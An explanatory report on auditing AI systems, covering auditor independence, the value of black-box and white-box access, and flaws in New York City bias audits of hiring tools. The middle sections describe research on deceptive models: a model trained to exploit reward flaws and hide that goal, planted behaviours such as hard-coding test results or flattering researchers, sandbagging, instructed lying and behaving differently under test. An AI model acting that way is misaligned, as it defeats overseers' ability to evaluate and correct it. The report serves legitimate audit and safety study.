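Auditors that sell other services to the same client have a further conflict of interest, because they may hesitate to criticise a system they helped design or to risk losing a larger consulting contract. US law limits the other services that financial auditors may sell to the companies they audit. New York City's rule bars a bias auditor that helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or that has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. It still lets the employer choose and pay the auditor.

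### Who appoints and pays AI auditors

Judging by how few reports are public, the market for Local Law 144 audits is small. It also appears to be concentrated, since Gerchick and colleagues sometimes found one report on an auditor's website and then several more by the same firm. Employers can share an audit. Gerchick and colleagues counted only 13 distinct reports among the 18 postings that Wright and colleagues found. If a vendor commissions an audit that many of its customers rely on, the auditor has more to lose by upsetting that vendor than by upsetting a single employer.

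The law sets no pass mark, so an auditor that tells a client its tool has "passed" is applying its own standard. Because clients can withhold bad reports, outsiders could not tell from a long run of published passes whether an auditor was lenient or strict.

A lenient AI auditor would probably select the data or models that give the most favourable result, rather than invent numbers as auditors did in Gujarat. Gerchick and colleagues cite concerns about this practice, called "discrimination-hacking". Each calculation in such an audit could be correct, so a second analyst would need to repeat the choice of data as well as the arithmetic.

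Frontier developers have similar power over their reviewers. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that staff wait before moving between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the client pay the auditor. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have an interest in demand for assessments, although some of the proposals would also restrict them.

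According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the White House's agreement with six companies calls for outside assessments but does not define who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter requirements. The criticism is still important, because a developer could meet the commitment by hiring a firm that agrees to look at very little.

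METR has gone furthest in separating its income from the companies it assesses. It is funded mainly by donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But the companies give it access to their models and a significant number of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for assessments, so a developer that withdrew them after a critical report could damage much of METR's other work.

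This dependence did not stop METR from publicly criticising part of Anthropic's risk report in 2026, but one example is not enough to tell whether the dependence softened other findings. Donors may value a warning more than an all-clear, because METR's stated purpose is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes. If so, donor funding would reduce one bias but introduce another, and no outside body regularly repeats METR's work to detect either.

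### Whether reputation and liability are enough

Defenders of client payment can reply that an auditor's opinion is worth buying only if people trust it, and that a careless auditor risks lawsuits, fines or the loss of its licence. Duflo and colleagues found signs that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat, and they think reputation works better in markets with a few large audit firms. But they also say recent US history suggests that reputation is not enough without oversight. A large accounting firm with a reputation to protect cleared Facebook's privacy controls before the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

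The old system in Gujarat is strong evidence against relying only on reputation and the threat of being struck off. Auditors there faced both, yet they caught at most 35% of violations. Hardly anyone checked their readings, so an auditor who lied was unlikely to suffer for it. Many clients also seem to have wanted a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency would have attracted business.

Reputation works only if the people who rely on an audit find out when it was wrong and have some influence over who gets hired. Investors in listed companies can read PCAOB inspection reports on each audit firm, although the board keeps investigations and disciplinary proceedings confidential until they are final, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Job applicants in New York cannot look up how often a bias auditor has been wrong and have no say in who audits the employer.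 Reputation should matter more for frontier evaluators, because METR's donors and governments have reason to care whether its findings are accurate. But if the harm is a rare catastrophe, a poor evaluator could keep a good reputation for years.

Liability for AI auditors is weaker still. Under Local Law 144, employers can be fined, but an auditor that produces a poor report faces no penalty. An applicant who wanted to sue the auditor would have to discover the error and show that it caused harm. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, as long as it leaves no one without a remedy. Too much liability could discourage auditors from entering a field that needs more of them.

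The American system suggests that regular inspections can make it more acceptable for clients to pay their auditors, though without a comparison group nobody can say how much of the fall in deficiencies came from the inspections. A sensible first step for New York would be to follow the example of Gujarat's repeat readings and recalculate a random sample of bias audits from the original data. This would at least produce evidence that could affect auditors' reputations and justify penalties.

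### The shortage of qualified auditors

Most of these reforms depend on having enough auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, more certified auditors volunteered for the experiment than it needed, probably because the fee was good, and the researchers could assign them at random. Frontier auditing has no comparable pool. In an older post, *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR said that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything. It added that its future role would depend partly on whether it could recruit the necessary people without taking effort away from its research.

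Auditing AI systems also requires a mix of skills. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, from assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and evidence. Neither group is qualified to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without the full range of expertise could subcontract or form consortia. They also warn that the number of auditors must grow quickly without a loss of quality.

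The shortage makes independence harder to achieve. A waiting period between jobs at developers and auditors excludes, at least temporarily, some of the people who know frontier systems best. Random assignment helps little if only two or three organisations can do the work. Scarcity could give auditors some bargaining power, since a developer that dislikes one has few alternatives. But there are also few frontier developers. An auditor paid equally by six developers would lose a sixth of its income if one left, so it might still hesitate to publish a damaging report.

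## Setting the auditor's access, data and time

An independent auditor can miss a serious defect if it runs out of test cases or time, or if the company does not let it examine the part of the system where the defect appears. Frontier developers usually settle the auditor's access, data and time in individual contracts that, according to Brundage and colleagues, the public rarely sees.

### What each kind of access shows

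A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine how each layer works. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the system picks one. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but users may see only a summary of it.

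An auditor might get access to any of these, as well as to training data, internal documents and staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) explain what each kind of access is good for and what a company risks by granting it.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What companies fear |
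|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How the system behaves on the inputs tried | Misuse of versions without safeguards |
| Probabilities | How well the model performs, from fewer samples | Outsiders working out its size and architecture |
| Raw reasoning | Whether a failure reflects inability or a refusal | Less than for access to internals |
| Weights and activations | Hidden abilities, and weaknesses that ordinary prompts miss | Theft or reconstruction of the model |
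| Training data | What the model may have learned, including test questions | Competitors copying how the company selects data |
| Documents and staff | Whether the company did what it says it did | Leaks of security weaknesses, and lost staff time |

Researchers call the first row black-box access, and full access to weights and activations white-box access. Grey-box access falls between the two, but researchers disagree about its boundaries. Charnock and colleagues count raw reasoning as black-box access, while the glossary of Brundage and colleagues lists it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues count retraining the model on the auditor's own examples as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Because the labels are ambiguous, an audit report needs to list what the auditor could see.

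Companies can reduce some of the risks. Casper and colleagues describe letting the auditor run any analysis through an interface without being able to copy the weights. Auditors can also work on the company's premises or sign confidentiality agreements. A more ambitious option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides the auditor's tests from the company and the company's model from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

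These measures protect the model better than they protect the company's reputation or its other secrets. A finding can be commercially sensitive even if nobody copies the model's weights. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings might reveal trade secrets. An evaluator that works for several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

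### The argument over black-box access

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires more than sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, which is how outsiders had mostly audited the leading proprietary models. A model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny share of them. If it misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, the auditor will probably never find out. Output-only access also makes it hard to study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a model's dangerous answers, for example, the system looks safe, but the auditor does not learn what would happen if somebody got around the filter.

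With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's internals to search for inputs that cause failures, look for signs of what information it has stored, and retrain it to see whether a dormant ability appears. Casper and colleagues add that documents and training data, which they call "outside-the-box" access, help an auditor choose better tests and trace a problem to its cause. Some of these researchers work at Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models and would benefit from better access, though most are academics.

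Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argue that auditors need at least black-box access. A system's outputs are concrete evidence of what it does, whereas a document describes what it should do. Auditors can also use the same method whatever the system's design, and can easily query AI systems repeatedly. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

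The claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be "faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice" is harder to accept. Transluce found small effects suggesting that a model may behave differently when it appears to be talking to a tester. A dishonest developer could also send the auditor answers that the system did not give. Cen later helped to test how much access an auditor would need to catch a developer doing this.

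### Measuring what access, data and compute are worth

Goyal and colleagues treat the amount of access as one of three resources, along with data (the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has) and compute. To measure the value of these resources, they replace the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. Compute here means the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

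The researchers choose a task for which they know the right answers. They give the probe a fixed amount of each resource, train it on some cases and score it on others. They repeat this 64 times for every combination of resources, with different random starting conditions each time. They then draw lines through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a probe with little access and many queries scores the same as one with deep access and few queries, an auditor could trade one resource for the other. Each score is a lower bound, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

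The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model accepts 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 15 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.75. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3.

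This is expected, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs and the main difficulty is having too few of them. When acceptance rates are near 50%, chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about 10 percentage points with 50 people in each group, and by about one point with 5,000. Seeing the model's weights would therefore be of little help to an auditor who has records for only 100 applicants.

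The second task was to catch a developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. To make the substitution hard to spot, the researchers chose an input as close as possible to the real one that produced the opposite answer with similar confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

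When the probe had access only to the model's yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. At that score, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so a clean result provides no information. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, access to the raw score behind each answer raised the probe's score by 0.08. Then adding the layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. The resulting average of roughly 0.69 still leaves many mistakes, although it includes probes with very little data. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

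The probe can succeed because the internal signals do not match the input the developer claims to have used. A more determined developer might fake those signals too, though that is harder than changing a yes to a no. An auditor who runs the model directly, instead of relying on the developer's reported answers, would avoid much of the problem.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and in some cases the model also had a hidden instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if it gave the wrong answer about a statement that the model otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

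| Transcripts | Hidden layers visible | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 |

So adding one layer of activations helped the probe slightly more than using 30 times as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company that refuses to reveal the whole model could therefore still give an auditor much of what the auditor needs for this task. The benefit of full access varied by model. With only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, and full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral's model was also the only one for which more transcripts could make up for missing layers.

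The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, in which models gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. For most kinds of lie, more transcripts made the probes transfer slightly worse, probably because they learned details specific to the training examples. If a detector trained on instructed lies finds no lies in a commercial model, the auditor has therefore learned little about lies that arise in other ways.

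It is unclear how far these results apply to frontier audits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features. The language models had at most 72 billion parameters, and the lies came from a benchmark. The experiments also did not cover access to weights or training data, or auditors who choose each query based on earlier answers. The finding that the most valuable resource depends on the task seems more likely to hold than any of the numbers. It suggests that a law should specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit, as Goyal and colleagues also recommend.

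### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective, then asked four teams of human auditors to discover what was wrong with it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams succeeded. Goyal and colleagues note that the team that could only query the model failed, while a team with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded.

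This appears to support Casper and colleagues, but the evidence is weak. Only one team had black-box access, so its members may simply have been less skilled or less lucky. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data, which might contain direct clues to the objective.

Human teams cannot repeat the same game because they already know the answer, so Anthropic's researchers built AI agents to investigate the same model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also mentions that Anthropic searched Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals and other bad tendencies before releasing it.

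*AuditBench*, a larger follow-up, had an AI agent investigate 56 models with planted behaviours. The best black-box tools beat all the white-box ones. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against disclosing it, white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped the agent find it. But when the agent used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

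That tool counts as black-box, but ordinary chat interfaces do not offer it. The same is true of another successful tool, which lets the auditor write the beginning of the model's answer. An auditor limited to the public version of a product would have had only the basic chat, which had a 35.5% success rate. An auditor might do better to ask for this kind of control over the model's inputs before negotiating for weights.

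The white-box tools sometimes produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool that reads activations pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have followed the clue, so newer models may gain more from white-box access than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. But narrow training like that used to plant these behaviours leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so white-box tools could do worse on defects that arise naturally.

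*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that testers with limited time could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities, even with access to the models' internals. Permission to train the models helped the testers most.

Casper and colleagues were right that some tests are impossible without white-box access, as the results on manipulated answers clearly show. These later experiments give less support to the assumption that an auditor with more access will find more. An auditor with a fixed budget who spends time learning to use internal data has less time to improve prompts, and in *AuditBench* improving the prompts was usually the better use of that time.

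### Time and background information

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had one week.

In a week, an evaluator can run its existing tests and try some basic prompts, but it usually has no time to design a new test or to repeat one that failed for technical reasons. The lack of new tests matters most for a model with new abilities, because the existing tests may not measure them. A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change during the evaluation, so the evaluator ends up testing a version that nobody will use.

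Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline. For instance, an evaluator who can see that a model gave the right answer a probability of 30% does not need to ask the same question dozens of times to estimate that figure. More information about the model can also help an evaluator put results in context faster, although a large volume of it is less useful to someone without time to read it all.

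Background information can also make the tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tool definitions and code that real deployments use. Its tests became harder to tell apart from real use, and their average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested models' cheating rate did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests had not given a misleading result in this case, but they might for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

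A company can also share information without handing over documents. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is more useful than no information, but METR had to trust that the statement was true.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels. The first has black-box access, limited information and 20 business days, so a one-week evaluation would fall short of it. They think this level might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. The second also lets the auditor see the model's probabilities and retrain it, and provides more detail about the company's own tests. It would suit a model with significantly greater abilities, and they judged that companies could feasibly provide it. The third adds full access to activations, detailed information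 about training data, complete internal test reports and more time. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

### Which claims each level can support

An auditor needs far less access to show that a defect exists than to show that it does not. One genuine transcript of a model writing a working cyberattack proves that the model can do so. Even after 3,000 randomly chosen tests with no failures, an auditor can be only about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. That conclusion applies only to inputs like those tested, and only if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

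Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions. The AALs put more weight on examining the company as a whole than the levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues do.

| Level | Length and access | A claim it could support | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one model, probabilities, raw reasoning and a few documents | The auditor's tests found no evidence of a named dangerous ability | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
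| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internals, safety documents, records and interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
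| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it wants to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels would need new technology, such as reliable ways to account for all the computing power a company uses.

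The scale ranks audits by how much the auditor saw and did, but nobody has measured the detection rate at any of its levels. The *AuditBench* results show that auditors with more access do not always find more. A high level is therefore evidence of effort and opportunity, and separate evidence is needed to show that the methods work, such as tests on planted defects.

Together, the scale and the experiments show fairly clearly what an auditor can honestly say. An auditor with access only to outputs can report failures it has seen and estimate how often they occur on a stated set of inputs, but it cannot say that a model lacks an ability. This access may be enough for a bias audit if the auditor has plenty of data and good reason to believe the outputs are genuine. With access to raw reasoning and probabilities, the auditor can estimate more precisely and better distinguish a model that fails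 a test from one that refuses to take it.

If an auditor can examine a model's activations and retrain the model, and still fails to bring out a dangerous ability, it has stronger evidence that the ability is absent. The auditor still could not certify that the model does not lie, because lie detectors transfer poorly to new kinds of lie. With access to the training data, the auditor could check whether the model had already seen the test questions.

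An auditor needs documents and interviews to establish whether a company followed its own safety policy, because querying the model cannot show this. But documents and interviews are a poor substitute for querying the model when the auditor also wants to assess how it behaves. The researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved.

A company may still refuse an auditor's request. If it does so without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial audit standards already provide. They also recommend a fair process for settling disputes. An auditor without the standing to draw such an inference could at least publish a list of what it requested and did not receive.

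## Running a bias audit of a hiring tool

A bias audit under Local Law 144 requires little access to the hiring tool. The auditor needs a record of each applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and result, and can do the required arithmetic in a spreadsheet. Most problems come from the records.

### The calculation

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's final rule sets different calculations for tools that select applicants and tools that score them. For a selection tool, such as software that picks people to interview, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. For a scoring tool, the auditor calculates what the rule calls the scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

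The auditor then compares the groups:

impact ratio = the group's rate / the rate of the most favoured group

The auditor does this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit has 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. The combinations can reveal a disparity that the ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity understate. In one of the rule's worked examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but 0.33 for Asian women.

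That last figure depends on 12 women, three of whom scored above the median. To avoid drawing conclusions from a handful of people, the rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must explain the omission and still publish the group's size and rate. But because the threshold is a percentage, the auditor in the "culture fit" example must calculate a ratio for four Pacific Islander men, who make up 2.4% of the applicants, while an auditor with a pool of a million applicants could omit the ratio for a group of 19,000.

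In another of the rule's examples, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor could have left this ratio out, because the group makes up less than 1% of the data.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues found that published reports left out 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for Eticas, a firm that sells bias audits, recommend abolishing the 2% rule. Their census figures imply that if applicants matched the city's population, auditors could omit six of the 14 combined categories: men and women who are Native American, Pacific Islander or of more than one race. Abolishing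 the rule would restore those groups' ratios but would also produce more ratios like the one that depends on 17 women. Requiring a minimum number of people in each category and a margin of error for each ratio would probably work better.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights, according to its Q&A for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits.

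Many readers will therefore rely on the four-fifths rule, which is unreliable for small groups. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of race, and the most favoured group's selection rate is exactly 50%. In a group of 30, chance will push the ratio below 0.8 about 10% of the time. In a group of 300, this will almost never happen. An audit with 23 ratios, several of them for small groups, can easily include a low one even if the tool is fair.

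### What the published audits report

Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. When the researchers counted each audit's sex, race and combined results as separate sets, 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of those sets, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

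*Null Compliance* found that only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. Much of the gap between that figure and the 53% arises because the 53% counts audits with at least one low ratio, while *Null Compliance* counts individual ratios. The two studies also used different samples. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios will contain at least one. The tools' actual performance is probably somewhere between what the two figures suggest.

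In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This is impossible under the legal definition, which divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. But all except one of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group. Its way of combining results sometimes produced a comparison group that did not have the highest rate. In the remaining audit, the auditor seems to have chosen the comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data.

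There is a reasonable argument for excluding tiny groups from the comparison. If a tool selects four of the five members of one group, every group with a 50% selection rate gets a ratio of 0.63 because of those five people. But excluding the group with the highest rate lowers the comparison rate, which raises every other group's ratio. A group with a 42% rate has a ratio of 0.70 when the highest rate is 60%, and 0.84 when it is 50%. Two reports may therefore give the same ratio for tools that treat applicants quite differently.

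For some tools, a high rate is bad for the applicant. The collection includes audits of plagiarism-detection software from HackerRank, which tests programmers. If such a tool flags 10% of men and 5% of women, women get an impact ratio of 0.5, which looks like evidence of bias against women even though the tool accuses them less often. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of ratios.

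The researchers also found simpler mistakes. In some reports, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants in the same table. The rule requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find it for 86% of audits. For 62%, they could not tell which job the tool was for.

### Pooled data and test data

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the type of data in the remaining 9%.

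Historical data may come from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. Pooling helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a reliable audit. An employer that has used the tool must contribute its own records, but the rule sets no minimum share. First-time users need not contribute any.

Pooling can hide a problem at one employer, as in this invented case:

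| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both employers | 520 of 1,100 | 540 of 1,100 | 0.96 |

Employer B could lawfully publish the ratio of 0.96.

Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at neither employer. Suppose one employer has 900 male and 100 female applicants and selects half of each group. Another has 100 male and 900 female applicants and selects a tenth of each group. In the pooled data, the tool selected 460 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.30 times the men's.

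Readers could allow for these effects if reports showed how much data each employer supplied, but Gerchick and colleagues found that it was often impossible to tell. They also found "silent duplicates", their term for identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington about tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some underlying results. Pooling may explain this, and it would be lawful, but an applicant who found four reassuring reports might think that each employer had tested its own use of the tool. Duplicates also give some results extra weight in the study's percentages.

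Employers may use test data if they have too little historical data for what the rule calls a "statistically significant" audit. The department has not defined that phrase or set any requirements for test data, except that the published summary must explain where the data came from. It also allows test data when employers do not collect demographic data from applicants. An employer may be able to avoid an audit of its real decisions by never asking applicants for their sex or race.

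One audit in the collection used applicant scores from a random-number generator. Such scores have no connection with race or sex, so about half of each group will score above the median and the ratios will be close to 1 unless the groups are small. An audit like this is as likely to flag a fair tool as an unfair one, even one that rejects every Black applicant. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. A third relied entirely on test data and presented its results on a dashboard that marked them all green, for "clear".

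An auditor could get more informative test data by running the real tool on pairs of applications that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's race or sex. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino consider this kind of counterfactual test essential, because a tool can discriminate through information that correlates with race, such as the languages a person speaks.

The department also lets employers limit historical data to a particular period or region, though it says the audit should explain why. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspected from the population figures in some published audits that the data did not come from New York. They recommend using only data from the previous 12 months of hiring relevant to the city.

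### Applicants of unknown sex or race

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants the tool had assessed. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those without. The rule requires the auditor to count these people but excludes them from the ratios. The department does not let auditors use software to infer an applicant's sex or race.

To see how much this could matter, suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and also assesses 60 applicants of unknown sex. The published ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a ratio like this could move if every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question. If x is the number of unknown applicants, the group's true rate lies between

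selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

The lower limit is calculated as if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit as if it selected them all. In both cases, the other groups' rates stay the same. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else. In this example, they would be 30 women and 30 men.

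| Assumption about the 60 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Ratio to the men's 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women, none selected | 40 of 160 | 0.50 |
| All women, all selected | 100 of 160 | 1.25 |
| 30 women, none selected | 40 of 130 | 0.62 |
| 30 women, all selected | 70 of 130 | 1.08 |

A result of 1.25 would mean that women were the favoured group, and the rule would then give men a ratio of 0.80.

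In the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of ratios could fall below 0.8 if all those applicants belonged to one group. Under the milder assumption, 28% could. There were often so few Native American and Pacific Islander applicants that even a little missing data meant their ratios could take almost any value.

Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools have a low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. A tool is also unlikely to select all of them or none. The 28% figure is probably more useful, but it too depends on an untested assumption, that people who decline to state their race are similar to those who state it.

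The researchers recommend that auditors publish such limits, along with the selection rate for the unknown applicants, which they can usually calculate. That rate would show whether the tool selects unusually few of the people who withhold the information, but it would not necessarily narrow the limits much. If the tool selected 27 of the 60 unknown applicants in the example, those 27 could all be men and the other 33 all women, in which case the women's ratio would still be about 0.50. Obtaining the missing answers from a random sample of the 60 would help more.

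### What a correct audit leaves out

Even with complete records from a single employer, the audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity. One of the best-known cases of biased hiring software concerned age. According to *Null Compliance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, settled a case in 2023 over a system that automatically screened out older applicants. An auditor could have found this by also calculating a ratio for age, but Local Law 144 does not require one.

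A lawsuit against Workday, a large vendor of hiring software, alleges discrimination based on age, disability and race. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that the plaintiff applied for 80 to 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's tools and was rejected every time. Workday said the suit was without merit, and a judge dismissed the original complaint but let the plaintiff file a new one. A court has since conditionally certified a nationwide age-discrimination action, according to *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for checking the claims of AI agents. Certification does not establish that the software discriminates, but even a perfect Local Law 144 audit would provide no evidence about the age and disability claims.

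The impact ratio also does not show whether a tool measures anything relevant to the job. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for English. A tool that gave everyone random scores would be useless to the employer and unfair to good applicants, but in a large pool its ratios would all be close to 1.

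A low ratio can also come from a tool that measures a skill the job requires, so anti-discrimination law has further tests. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes amendments under which an employer whose AI system has a discriminatory impact must show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same need. The bias audit does not require this evidence.

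For scoring tools, the calculation ignores the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's ratio would be 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.25. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

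The way software displays its results can also act as a cut-off. Lam, Lange and colleagues' *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) gives the example of a system that lists candidates over several pages. Recruiters are much more likely to contact the people on the first page, so an auditor might need to compare who appears there.

People make further decisions after the tool makes its recommendations, so a tool might recommend equal shares of men and women to managers who hire twice as many of the men. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino report that in their own audits, technical choices before the model runs and human choices afterwards could both significantly affect who got the job.

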